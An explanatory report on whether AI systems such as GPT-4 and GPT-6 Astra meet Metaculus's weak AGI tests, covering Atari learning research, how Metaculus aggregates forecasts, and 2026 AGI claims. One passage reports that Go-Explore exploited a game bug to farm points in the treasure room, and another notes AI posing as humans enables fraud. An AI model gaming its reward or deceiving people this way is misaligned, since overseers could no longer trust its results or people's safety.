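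This matters for PaLM 2, whose score is close to the 90 per cent threshold. With 1,267 sentences, chance alone can move a result by a point or two, and a reworded set could easily push the score below the threshold. However, Metaculus does not require a system to pass every robust version of the test, and later models are much stronger than PaLM 2. This test has the clearest record of the three, because general models have the ability it measures and the criterion requires little more than a score that developers have already published.

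### The SAT, from text and from pictures

GPT-4 passed the SAT mathematics test, which required a score of 600 out of 800. OpenAI reported a score of 700, around the 89th percentile, when it released the model in March 2023. GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, had scored 590.

However, Metaculus requires the system to work from images of the exam pages. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the questions as text and added an image only when a question needed one, such as a graph or a diagram. OpenAI also used practice exams from 2022–2023 editions, slightly later than the "circa-2015-2020" exams in the criterion, although a panel would have to be very strict to reject a result for that reason.

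GPT-4 would probably also have passed if it had read the test from images of its pages. A version that received no images scored 690, only ten points less than the version that did. To fail, GPT-4 would have had to lose another 100 points by misreading the pages. That is conceivable for a model from early 2023, which could misread small print. It is very unlikely for the leading models of 2026, which routinely read scanned documents and do far more difficult mathematics.

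Contamination is also a concern here. OpenAI looked for exam questions in GPT-4's training data, scored the model with and without any it found, and reported the lower result. This was a sensible precaution, but outsiders could not repeat the check because OpenAI did not release the data. Because Metaculus appears to have dropped its limit on SAT exams in the training data, OpenAI's result mainly lacks the page images.

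### Who could accept these results?

Metaculus has no procedure for accepting the tests one at a time, so the entries in Mollick's tally are unofficial, even where the evidence for them is good.

An answer to Metaculus's separate question on whether an AI would pass the "silver" Turing test by 2026 would be a useful precedent. As of December 2024, Metaculus had closed that question to new forecasts, with the combined forecast at 60 per cent, but had not resolved it. Jones and Bergen's results came out a few months later. A positive answer would not bind the panel on the weak AGI question, but it would make it awkward for the panel to interpret the same prize more strictly.

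A developer would not need to do much to pass all three tests with one current model. A computer can mark WinoGrande, and the SAT requires only a scanned paper. The model could use a persona for the conversation test and drop it for the other two without becoming a different system, since a persona is just text in the prompt. The conversation test would be the hard part because it needs informed judges, human volunteers and enough rounds to make it plausible that the model passes "reliably".

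Developers may also be reluctant to advertise success in that test. Hager and colleagues list fraud, misinformation and fake public support among the harms that AI systems can cause by posing as people. A company can publicise a mathematics score with little risk, but proof that its model can convince experts it is human would also interest regulators and fraudsters. The necessary evidence may therefore have to come from academics like Jones and Bergen, if they choose to run a Loebner-style final.

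## Has an AI system passed the Atari game test?

In September 2026 Joey Krug published a video of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month, reaching the third level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Specialised programs had got that far years earlier, but they needed much more than 100 hours of practice and could only play games. Krug's run is the best evidence so far that a general-purpose model can meet the last of the four weak AGI criteria. However, Krug doubted that it met the criterion's detailed requirements, and one reason for doubt is that the game paused while Astra reasoned.

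### Why trial and error failed

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and training makes those that led to a reward more likely in future. This works well for *Breakout*, where even a random player soon hits the ball and scores. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) points out that in *Montezuma's Revenge* a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points. Until then, the program cannot tell which attempts are promising.

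In the opening room, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to a ledge, climb down again, get past a rolling skull and climb up to a key. One bad jump can end the attempt. If this took only 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a program choosing at random would succeed about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. In the real game, slightly different moves often work equally well, but reaching the key takes many more choices.

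Programs that were excellent at other games therefore did terribly at this one. MuZero, which DeepMind also trained to play chess and Go, scored zero, while human players averaged 4,753. The usual remedy was to give the program an extra reward for reaching situations it had rarely seen. By 2019 the best programs trained this way averaged about 11,500 points, but they seldom finished the first level.

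### How much practice 100 hours allows

The Metaculus limit of 100 hours of play equals 21.6 million frames, since the Atari console ran at 60 frames a second. Researchers often train a program on each game for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours, which is more than nine times the limit.

Some papers report decisions instead of frames. Programs usually choose an action once every four frames, so 21.6 million frames allow 5.4 million decisions. Mistaking decisions for frames makes a program seem to learn four times as fast as it does.

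Some researchers use a much tighter limit, the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows 100,000 decisions, or less than two hours of play. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) thought this would probably prevent any meaningful learning in games as hard to explore as *Montezuma's Revenge*. The 100 hours in the weak AGI question are therefore demanding for a program that learns from scratch, but probably generous for a person.

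Metaculus has also asked when AI will learn the game in under 30 minutes, in *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021). In May 2025 the question's 61 forecasters had a median date of 29 January 2026. They put a quarter of their probability before 3 March 2025, which had already passed, so some forecasts were probably out of date.

### Go-Explore

*When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (Anthony, 2017), a Metaculus question, covered only this game and not the other weak AGI tests. Its 90 forecasters estimated that an AI would succeed in June 2019. Researchers at the ride-hailing company Uber achieved this slightly earlier, in January 2019.

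In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) thought rewards for novelty failed for two reasons. A program might find two promising areas, explore one and forget how to get back to the other. Or it might try to return to a promising area but die on the way, because it kept adding random moves to explore.

The program Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached in a game. It shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels, so that screens that look almost the same count as one place. It then picks a place from the archive, returns there, makes up to 100 random moves and stores anything new it finds. It returns by loading a saved state of the game instead of playing its way back.

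This search produces a list of moves that works only if the game's timing is the same each time. The researchers therefore added a second stage, in which they trained a neural network on the best lists. The network started near the end of a successful run and learned to finish from there. It then started from earlier and earlier points until it could play from the beginning, even when the researchers added random delays and made some button presses last too long.

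The trained networks scored 43,763 on average, compared with 34,900 for human experts. Another version also used code written by the researchers to recognise the room, the level, the explorer's position and the keys, and averaged 666,474. A later version of the work, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), raised this average to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

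A program can get a high score without exploring the whole game. Go-Explore found a bug that let it stay in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points kept appearing. Of the 57 runs that finished the first level without game-specific help, 51 got their best score this way, so the researchers trained the networks only on lists of moves that did not use the bug. Metaculus avoids this problem by counting rooms instead of points.

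Go-Explore came closest to the 100-hour limit with the game-specific code, when its search finished the first level after an average of 57.6 million frames, or about 267 hours. But the search loaded saved states, which a player using standard controls can't do, and this cut the number of frames at least tenfold. The search also produced only a list of moves. Turning such lists into a network that could play took more than four billion further frames.

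### Agent57 and its successor

DeepMind's Agent57 did not need saved states. It received one extra reward for reaching situations that were new in the current attempt and another for situations that had been rare throughout its training. It learned 32 styles of play, ranging from heavy exploration to simply collecting points, and a controller gave more practice to the styles that were scoring the most points.

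Agent57 averaged 9,352 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, about twice the human average. It was the first program of its kind to beat the human average on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection. However, it needed more than five billion frames to do so on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 78 billion on *Skiing*, which took the longest.

Two years later, MEME, a program by Kapturowski and colleagues, beat the human average on all 57 games within 390 million frames. It still scored only 2,863 on *Montezuma's Revenge* after 200 million frames, so it must have needed between nine and 18 times the Metaculus limit to pass the human average on that game. This was a large improvement on Agent57. Beating the average is also easier than exploring all 24 rooms.

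| Amount of practice | Game frames | Equivalent play | Multiple of the Metaculus limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari 100k benchmark | 400,000 | 1.9 hours | 0.02 |
| Metaculus limit | 21.6 million | 100 hours | 1 |
| Go-Explore's search finishes level 1, with game-specific code | 57.6 million | 267 hours | 2.7 |
| Go-Explore's search finishes level 3, with game-specific code | 173 million | 801 hours | 8 |
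| Common training run | 200 million | 926 hours | 9.3 |
| MEME beats the human average on all 57 games | 390 million | 75 days | 18 |
| Go-Explore's search finishes level 1, without game-specific code | 640 million | 123 days | 30 |
| Go-Explore's second stage, without game-specific code | 4.35 billion | 2.3 years | 201 |
| Agent57 beats the human average on *Montezuma's Revenge* | More than 5 billion | More than 2.6 years | More than 231 |

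None of these programs could have met the weak AGI question's criteria, even if they had learned much faster. Agent57 uses one training method for every game, but it cannot discuss what it is doing or answer an exam question. Connecting it to a language model would have created the kind of "cobbled together" system that the question excludes.

### General-purpose models try the game

A language model has a large advantage over a program that learns the game from scratch, because it has already learned that ladders are for climbing and keys open doors. It can identify the key as a goal without first earning points for reaching it. For a long time, language models had more trouble reading the screen accurately and moving at the right moment.

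An informal test of Operator, OpenAI's early agent for using a computer, illustrates this. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes a simplified platform game designed to be about as conceptually complex as the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Operator recognised the hazards and worked out how to use a poorly explained grappling tool. It then got stuck on a ladder because it could not see that it was moving up. After its user told it to keep pressing the button, it finished the game.

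The essay concludes that Operator met the original intention of the Metaculus criterion, but that the real game's visual and motor demands were far beyond it. The first conclusion seems too generous, because the test removed much of what makes the real game hard and a person gave advice at the critical moment.

Krug's video is much stronger evidence because Astra played *Montezuma's Revenge* itself. Getting to level 3 is also a substantial achievement. In the 2019 Go-Explore experiments, only one of 100 searches without game-specific code got past level 2.

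Other tests suggest that Astra's success was not a fluke. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* reports that a user called CozyBlaze had the model play *Portal*, a 3D puzzle game. The model finished in about 24 hours without a walkthrough, although the set-up included a modified software tool.

Its record in *Minecraft*, an open-ended building and survival game, was more mixed. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* (2026) describes a 141-hour test by the evaluation company Vals AI. Astra got further than any earlier AI system, but then lost its most valuable items when a monster exploded beside the chest holding them, and spent the next several hours farming potatoes. Recovering from failures also matters in the Atari test, which allows 100 hours of play. Recovery is easier in *Montezuma's Revenge*,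 though, because a player who loses every life can start again.

### Does Krug's run meet the criterion?

The criterion requires the system to learn from "just visual inputs". Astra can interpret images, so this should not be a serious obstacle. But a simulator can also supply the explorer's coordinates or a text description of the room, which would make the task much easier. A panel would need the code or a log of the inputs to check what information the model received, because a video of the game shows only what happened on the screen.

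"Standard controls" should mean the joystick and button inputs. Requiring a physical joystick would be unreasonable, and the earlier research programs also sent their commands directly to a simulator. Loading saved states should not count, because it would let a player retry a difficult jump without replaying everything before it.

The pauses are harder to judge. The original Atari 2600, which researchers usually simulate, had no pause button. If the game freezes while Astra thinks, Astra can spend a minute planning a jump that a person has to time in a fraction of a second. A strict interpretation of "real-time play" would disqualify the run.

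However, the criterion refers to the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests that the limit applies to game time. Researchers have always counted frames this way. Agent57 practised on 256 copies of the game at once, and nobody expected it to keep pace with a real console. If a simulator may run faster than normal, it seems reasonable to let it pause for the agent as well.

Whether thinking time counts towards the limit could easily decide the result. Suppose a model makes four decisions for each second of game time and thinks for ten seconds before each one. An hour of play would then take 40 hours of real time. The model could play for 100 hours if only game time counted, but would use up its allowance after two and a half hours of play if thinking time counted too.

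Reaching level 3 does not prove that Astra explored all 24 rooms. A player finishes a level by reaching the treasure room and can skip some side rooms on the way. Ecoffet and colleagues noticed that programs rewarded for novelty often explored dead ends that earned them no points. A model can finish faster by skipping those rooms.

Adding up rooms from different levels would not solve this. Go-Explore's searches without game-specific code found 35 rooms on average, but this included rooms beyond level 1, so a total above 24 doesn't show that a run covered the whole first level. The natural interpretation is that a system must visit every room on that level. A list of the rooms Astra entered would show whether it did. If it missed a few, visiting those too would probably be a modest extra challenge, since it can already reach level 3.

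It is also unclear how much Astra learned from playing. People have published maps, walkthroughs and research papers about the game for decades, and Astra's training data probably included some of them. Astra may therefore have had the locations of the keys from training, whereas Go-Explore had to find them by playing.

The criterion doesn't clearly forbid this knowledge. It excludes help from anything other than "visual inputs" while the system learns the game, but a general-purpose model inevitably starts with some knowledge, as a person does. Excluding every model that had read about the game would make the test almost impossible to run. It would be fairer to look for improvement during play, such as a model changing its strategy after dying at an unfamiliar trap. Researchers could also rearrange the rooms so that a memorised map would be useless.

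### Can Astra learn games it does not know?

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, provides better evidence about learning. ARC Prize, which runs it, released it in March 2026, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra*. The games, all of which people can solve, have no instructions, so a player has to experiment to discover the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win.

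ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two sets of results for the same model, each using a different harness (the software that passes screens to the model and sends its actions back). Each column below also gives the cost of the test to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
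| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |

With the standard harness, Astra keeps between requests only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness also preserves Astra's internal reasoning, and compresses the record when it becomes too long.

This probably explains most of the gap. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored at least 98 per cent at all four effort settings, so even medium effort was enough to work out nearly all the games. When its reasoning was not preserved, extra effort raised its score a great deal but never made up for the loss. Poor notes may make the model rediscover rules it has already found, which would also help explain why the standard tests cost more.

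OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9 per cent figure. The standard result is better for comparing models from different companies because, as AGI Society notes, that harness is neutral between providers. The higher score seems more relevant to the weak AGI question, since Metaculus asks about a "software system", and memory that works across many tasks is a reasonable part of one.

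The results make it less likely that Astra needed a walkthrough to understand *Montezuma's Revenge*. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, so it was not winning through prolonged trial and error. ARC Prize also saw it turn the mechanics of unfamiliar games into logical rules and invent a shorthand to track what was happening. Similar methods would help with the keys, doors and traps in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

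The evidence is weaker on timing and endurance. ARC-AGI-3's games are turn-based, so they don't test whether Astra could dodge a skull in real time. They are also fairly short. ARC Prize's estimate of human energy costs assumes that a person attempts nine of them in 90 minutes. Exploring 24 rooms means keeping track of much more. ARC Prize also cautions that the benchmark's fixed rules and goals do not capture the complexity of the real world, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

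### No known ruling

Metaculus does not appear to have ruled on Krug's video, and no stricter repeat of the run appears to be public. If only time inside the game counts, Astra can probably meet the Atari criterion, or come close enough that another run with a complete log would settle the question. If the game may not be paused, the run in Krug's video does not meet the criterion.

Even if Astra were judged to have passed the game test, it would still have to pass the other three, and the conversation test is the most likely obstacle. If a panel eventually accepted Astra based on its release and Krug's video, the recorded date would probably be in September 2026.

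## How do forecasters arrive at a date, and how has it moved since 2020?

In July 2026 the median date on Metaculus was 3 September 2027, so a recorded date in September 2026 would be about a year earlier than forecasters expected. The median was 2050 when the question was new. It fell to early 2026 within about three years, gradually moved later to mid-2028, and then moved almost ten months earlier in about five weeks.

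News about AI caused some of these movements. Others probably came from the way Metaculus combines forecasts, or from time passing without an announcement.

### Drawing a curve

As Metaculus' *FAQ* explains, users enter a forecast by shaping a curve over the possible dates, and the area under any part of the curve is the probability that the answer falls in that range. One slider moves the peak, and others change the shape. Users can also combine up to five bell-shaped curves and choose the weight of each.

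This helps people who see two very different possibilities. For example, someone might think a company will either run the four tests soon or lose interest for years. They could put 60 per cent of their probability under a narrow hump around 2027 and 40 per cent under a wide one around 2040.

The scale for Metaculus's weak AGI question runs from March 2020 to 2200. It has no option for "never", but users can put probability on dates after 2200. The combined forecast for those later dates was 1.5 per cent on 18 July 2025 and 2.3 per cent six weeks later.

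Users gain nothing by allowing for the chance that Metaculus will close the question without scoring it, so these small shares do not show that forecasters were confident of a clear verdict. The curve is best understood as a forecast of the date if the question gets an answer.

### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

Metaculus keeps only each user's latest forecast and ranks these from oldest (rank 1) to newest. A forecast with rank *n* gets a weight proportional to e^√n. For a question about dates, Metaculus then uses these weights to average the users' probability curves and takes the median of the result.

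The weights heavily favour recent forecasts. With 1,800 forecasters, the newest forecast has about 1.2 per cent of the total weight, the newest 57 have half, and the newest 186 have 90 per cent. The oldest 1,000 together have less than 0.01 per cent, so the median is much closer to the view of a few dozen recent forecasters than to that of all 1,800.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) gives the same formula but describes *n* as a count of one person's successive forecasts. Under that version, people who updated often would get more weight even if others had forecast more recently. Metaculus's own account, in which *n* ranks forecasters against one another, is the better authority.

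Averaging the curves also makes the interquartile range reflect disagreement between people as well as each person's own uncertainty. Suppose forecasters with 70 per cent of the weight are sure that weak AGI will arrive before 2030, and the rest are sure that it will arrive after 2032. The upper quartile (the later end of the range) is then after 2032. If a few new forecasters who expect the earlier date raise that group's weight to 76 per cent, the upper quartile moves to before 2030, although nobody has changed their mind.

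### Scores that give little reason to update

Metaculus scores a forecast about dates by the height of the user's probability curve at the correct date. The *Scores FAQ* explains that the site takes the natural logarithm of this height, so doubling the height always adds the same amount (0.69 before rescaling). A user who puts almost all their probability on the wrong year gets a very low score. To limit this penalty, Metaculus adds a small, uniform amount of probability across the whole range.

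This kind of score is "proper", meaning that users score best on average by entering what they believe. Metaculus publishes two scores based on it. The Baseline score compares the user's curve with a flat one that treats all dates alike, and the Peer score compares it with other users' curves.

However, Metaculus averages the scores over a question's whole scheduled life, and the weak AGI question is scheduled to close in 2200. If it resolved with a date in September 2027, fewer than eight of its 180 years would be scored normally, and Metaculus would enter zeros for the rest. A user who had earned a Baseline score of 100 every day since January 2020 would finish with about 4. An update that improved someone's score by 50 points for a month would add about 0.02 to their final score.

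The zeros stop users from gaining by exaggerating the chance of an early date, since the question can resolve early only if the answer is an early date. But on a question that stays open for 180 years, they also remove nearly all the reward for keeping a forecast current. People who update their forecasts on it probably do so because the subject interests them.

Metaculus also calculates "spot" scores, which count only the forecasts standing at one moment. For this question, that moment was 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened, so nobody who joined later can earn a spot score.

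### Outdated and copied forecasts

Metaculus automatically withdraws a forecast after 10 per cent of the question's lifetime, unless the user updates the forecast or has changed this setting. On a question that runs for a year, that is about five weeks. On the weak AGI question the default period is 18 years, so a forecast from January 2020 could stand until 2038.

Forecasts that old have too little weight to matter much. A forecast several months old can matter much more, because the formula weights forecasts by their order and ignores the time between them. Between 18 July and 5 September 2025, the number of forecasters rose by only 12. If no existing user had updated in those seven weeks, a forecast from mid-July would still have had 86 per cent as much weight as the newest one.

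Outdated forecasts usually make the median too early, because they leave probability on dates that have already passed. Suppose they have 10 per cent of the weight and lie entirely in the past. The up-to-date forecasts, which have the other 90 per cent, need to supply only 40 points for the total to reach 50 per cent. The published median is therefore the date by which up-to-date forecasters see a 44 per cent chance (40/90), rather than 50 per cent.

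Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a feature that lets users who have not changed their minds re-enter an old forecast with one click. This moves the forecast to the top of the ranking, which helps if the user has thought about it again but restores full weight to an outdated forecast if the user clicks without thinking.

Copying the community's forecast causes a similar problem, because a copied forecast adds no information and reduces the weight of forecasts from people who have some. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) showed that, under one common type of score, a user who knows nothing about a question does better by entering the community's average than by not forecasting. A top-50 Metaculus forecaster who co-wrote the paper thought that someone could reach the site's top 100 within a few months this way. The paper adds that people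 who copy tend not to update often. Metaculus has since replaced the points system the paper discussed, but it acknowledges that copying the combined forecast can still earn a decent score.

### The record since 2020

The table below lists the medians whose recording dates are known at least roughly. The last column gives the time from the recording date to the median date.

| When recorded | Median | Interquartile range | Forecasters | Time ahead |
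| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not recorded | About 20 | About 30 years |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | Not recorded | Not recorded | About 20 years |
| About spring 2023 | January 2026 | Not recorded | 747 | Under 3 years |
| February to March 2025 | 2026 | 2025 to 2029 | 1,591 | 9 to 23 months |
| 30 June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | 20 November 2025 to 4 December 2029 | 1,645 | 19 months |
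| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 28 December 2025 to 9 May 2030 | 1,663 | 21 months |
| 5 September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | 10 January 2026 to 19 May 2030 | 1,675 | 19 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Not recorded | About 1,700 | 24 months |
| February 2026 | 20 February 2028 | Not recorded | Not recorded | About 24 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 11 November 2026 to March 2032 | About 1,700 | 24 months |
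| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | About 1,800 | 13 to 14 months |

The Decoder reported the first three medians in an article published after GPT-4's release in March 2023. The earliest median is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed, because so few people had taken part. With 20 forecasters, the newest forecast alone has 13 per cent of the weight in the median.

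The median moved most between 2022 and 2023, when it came almost 17 years earlier in about a year. According to The Decoder, advances in language models were probably the cause. The growing number of forecasters may have contributed, since people who joined because of ChatGPT or GPT-4 were probably more impressed by AI than the early users had been. The forecast for the stricter question on general AI moved even further over the same year, from mid-2057 to October 2031, so the change was not specific to the four weak AGI tests.

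For a time, Metaculus's median was earlier than January 2026. It was 18 October 2025 when a trader on Manifold opened a market on whether weak AGI would arrive by the end of 2025. By early 2025 the median was in 2026, and by 30 June it had moved into 2027.

Over the following year, the expected date kept moving later. From the end of June 2025 to 20 June 2026, every recorded median was between 19 and 25 months away. The lower quartile also moved later, and was between four and five and a half months away on every date for which it is known. For example, Metaculus showed a lower quartile of 10 January 2026 on 5 September 2025, and of 11 November 2026 on 20 June 2026.

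Forecasters thus kept giving about a 25 per cent chance that a qualifying system had already appeared or would appear within the next five months. A year without one is not strong evidence against these forecasts, because a year contains only about two and a half such periods. If each period had a 25 per cent chance of producing a qualifying system, the chance of a year without one would be about 49 per cent.

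The last median in the table, 3 September 2027, is the newest on record and dates from July at the latest. Some copies of the page carry an October 2026 date, but a search result from 26 July already contained the same figures, including the count of 682 comments. The forecast therefore predates both GPT-6 Astra's release and the *Montezuma's Revenge* run in September.

### What waiting does to a forecast

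A median can move later even if nobody becomes more pessimistic about AI. The forecast of 20 June 2026 put the chance of weak AGI at 25 per cent by 11 November 2026, 50 per cent by 23 June 2028 and 75 per cent by March 2032. If forecasters learn only that no qualifying system has appeared by 11 November, ruling out the dates already past moves the median to somewhere between June 2028 and March 2032.

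Forecasters must remove the 25 per cent probability they had assigned to dates up to 11 November. The new median is the date that splits the remaining 75 per cent in half. Half of 75 is 37.5, so the new median is the date by which the old forecast had reached 25 + 37.5 = 62.5 per cent.

The same calculation works for any date. If F(s) is the chance that the old forecast gave to the event happening by today, the new median is the date *m* for which:

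F(m) = (1 + F(s)) / 2

The new median is the 62.5 per cent point, halfway between 50 and 75. If the probability is spread evenly between June 2028 and March 2032, that point falls in early May 2030. The probability for each month probably declines over that period, which would put the median a little earlier. For example, if the chance of success in each month, given no earlier success, stayed constant, the new median would be about January 2030.

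Waiting less than five months would therefore move the median by well over a year and a half. The effect is so large because the June forecast had a quarter of its probability on dates up to 11 November. If almost all of its probability had been in the 2030s, waiting five months would have made little difference.

This calculation does not predict what Metaculus showed in November, because forecasters had already changed their views by July and the median had moved earlier. Under the same calculation, the July forecast's median would move from September 2027 to about October 2028 if forecasters learned only that no qualifying system had appeared by 23 September 2026.

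### When silence is not proof

The example assumes that everyone would know on 11 November whether a qualifying system had appeared. But Metaculus can backdate a resolution, so forecasters would know only that the question was still open. How much they could infer from that depends on how likely the question would be to stay open if a developer had already announced a qualifying system. The next table applies three values for this probability to the June 2026 forecast, again spreading the forecast's probability evenly.

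| Chance that the question would still be open despite a qualifying announcement | Probability left on dates up to 11 November 2026 | New median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | May 2030 |
| 50% | 14% | May 2029 |
| 100% | 25% | June 2028 |

In the middle row, half of the original 25 per cent remains, which is 12.5. Adding the 75 per cent on later dates gives 87.5, and 12.5 is about 14 per cent of that. In the bottom row, the fact that the question is still open provides no information, so the forecast does not change.

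The middle row seems more realistic than the top one, because nobody has to run the tests when a model comes out and the panel has no deadline. Even in December, a forecaster who thinks a panel might eventually accept Astra should still assign some probability to September 2026.

This makes it hard to tell how much of the combined forecast is out of date. A user who leaves 20 per cent of their probability on past dates may have forgotten about the question or may be betting on a backdated ruling, and the two look the same in the published figures.

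### Why the date slipped in 2025 and 2026

Between 30 June 2025 and 20 June 2026, a period of just under 12 months, the median moved about 16 and a half months later. Users gave little formal explanation for the change. Metaculus lets them vote on "key factors" that might make the date earlier or later, but on 30 October 2025 the two with the most votes were a Chinese war over Taiwan and, presumably as a joke, an AI enrolling at an art university in Vienna.

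The passage of time alone could explain the whole movement in the median. By linear interpolation, the forecast of 30 June 2025 gave a 37 per cent chance to dates up to 20 June 2026. Someone who later ruled out all of those dates and changed nothing else would have moved the median from February 2027 to about March 2029. The actual median in June 2026 was more than eight months earlier than that.

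So the date moved back less than it would have if forecasters had treated the quiet year as proof that no qualifying system had appeared. Some may have left probability on past dates, deliberately or not. Others may have become more optimistic about AI, which would have partly offset the delay. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but neither involves forecasters becoming more pessimistic.

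The forecast for general AI is also evidence that forecasters had not become more pessimistic about AI progress. Its median was June 2033 on 30 October 2025, April 2033 in a copy Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026, and February 2033 by 20 June 2026. It moved four months earlier while the weak AGI median moved eight months later. If forecasters had decided that AI progress was slowing, their date for the more demanding system should have moved later too.

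This comparison has two weaknesses. A few quiet months have less effect on a forecast centred on 2033 than on one centred on 2027. The general AI question may also have become easier during these months, if that was when Metaculus dropped its minimum score for each subject. Neither is evidence that forecasters had become more pessimistic about the technology.

Metaculus forecasters would have had little reason to think AI progress had slowed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened and found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but were also too cautious. Metaculus forecasters could have misjudged progress as well, so we can't tell from Todd's findings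 what they believed at the time, but the findings do make a real slowdown a poor explanation for the later dates.

A more plausible explanation is that forecasters doubted anyone would run the tests. By 2025 general models had done well on versions of three of the four tests, but no developer had put one system through all of them. Each new model released without such an attempt gave forecasters a reason to expect a longer gap between ability and recognition. Over the year, the upper quartile moved 27 months later, more than twice as far as the lower one. This fits with some forecasters starting to think the question could stay open for many years, although waiting would also have pushed the upper quartile back.

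There is little direct evidence of this doubt. One Manifold trader who bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a "unified system", not the general state of AI. At least some people, then, based their forecasts on the question's rules as much as on the technology, but this doesn't show that more of them did so in 2026 than in 2025.

Stricter readings of the criteria are the least supported explanation. No known change to the wording during this period made the weak AGI question harder, and the one important edit since 2023 made it easier by dropping the limit on SAT papers in the training data. Some users may have read the rules more closely and noticed that five-minute Turing tests would probably not count, but the figures show no clear effect.

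Some of the movement may also have been noise. Between 30 June and 18 July 2025, the median moved 12 weeks later, which is more than the passage of 18 days alone would explain. The question gained 18 forecasters in that period. If they were the most recent to forecast, together they had about a fifth of the total weight. A small group of sceptical newcomers could therefore have caused much of the jump, even if none of the other 1,645 forecasters changed their minds.

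The timing of the slip fits a mixture of causes. The median moved eight months later in the four months to 30 October 2025, then another eight months later in the eight months to June 2026. In the second period it slipped almost exactly as fast as time passed, so any extra doubt about the tests, the rules or AI itself probably entered the forecast during the summer and early autumn of 2025.

### The reversal of July 2026

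The median then moved earlier, from 23 June 2028 to 3 September 2027, in about five weeks. Elapsed time cannot explain this, since waiting only moves the forecast later. The upper quartile moved even further, from March 2032 to November 2029.

Many people seem to have taken part, as the weak AGI question gained 65 comments in those five weeks, compared with 52 in almost eight months before that. The newest 57 forecasts together have half the weight, so new forecasts could easily have replaced most of the influential ones in that time.

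Over the same five weeks, the median date for general AI moved 27 months earlier, to 8 November 2030. A more lenient reading of the weak AGI criteria would not explain this, because the general AI question has different tests. The simplest explanation is that active forecasters had become much more optimistic about AI progress overall.

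## Can a company's declaration or expert agreement count as recognition?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By the end of that weekend, OpenAI's president had welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and Nvidia's chief executive had announced that AGI was here. Neither man mentioned the four tests in Metaculus's weak AGI question, so their remarks could not settle the question.

Other forecasters use simpler tests of recognition, betting on whether a company will announce that it has built AGI or whether experts will agree that somebody has. For six months, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI also left that decision to a panel. None of these approaches requires a Loebner contest or a count of rooms in an Atari game, but the September claims were hard to judge under all of them.

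### What Brockman and Huang claimed

At a press briefing on the day GPT-6 Astra launched, Greg Brockman said "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the ..." according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. He added that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

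Someone at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman didn't answer yes or no, but said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". This account comes from the technology news site The New Stack, which Siegler quotes at length in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

Brockman was also vague about which model counted as AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said OpenAI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" somewhere between its previous model and its next one. AGI Society attributes his blunter remark, "I do think we're there", to this interview, but the published transcript doesn't contain it. The remark is close to what Axios reported from the briefing.

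Jensen Huang was much less guarded, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra and the 100,000 Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train it. He had first posted a figure of 300,000, then deleted it. He also promised 400,000 more chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

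Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts this as Huang's third such declaration. In March 2026 Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here, and defined it as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. His September post did not mention that definition. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could meet that test in theory, but that nobody had yet seen an AI agent build such a business alone.

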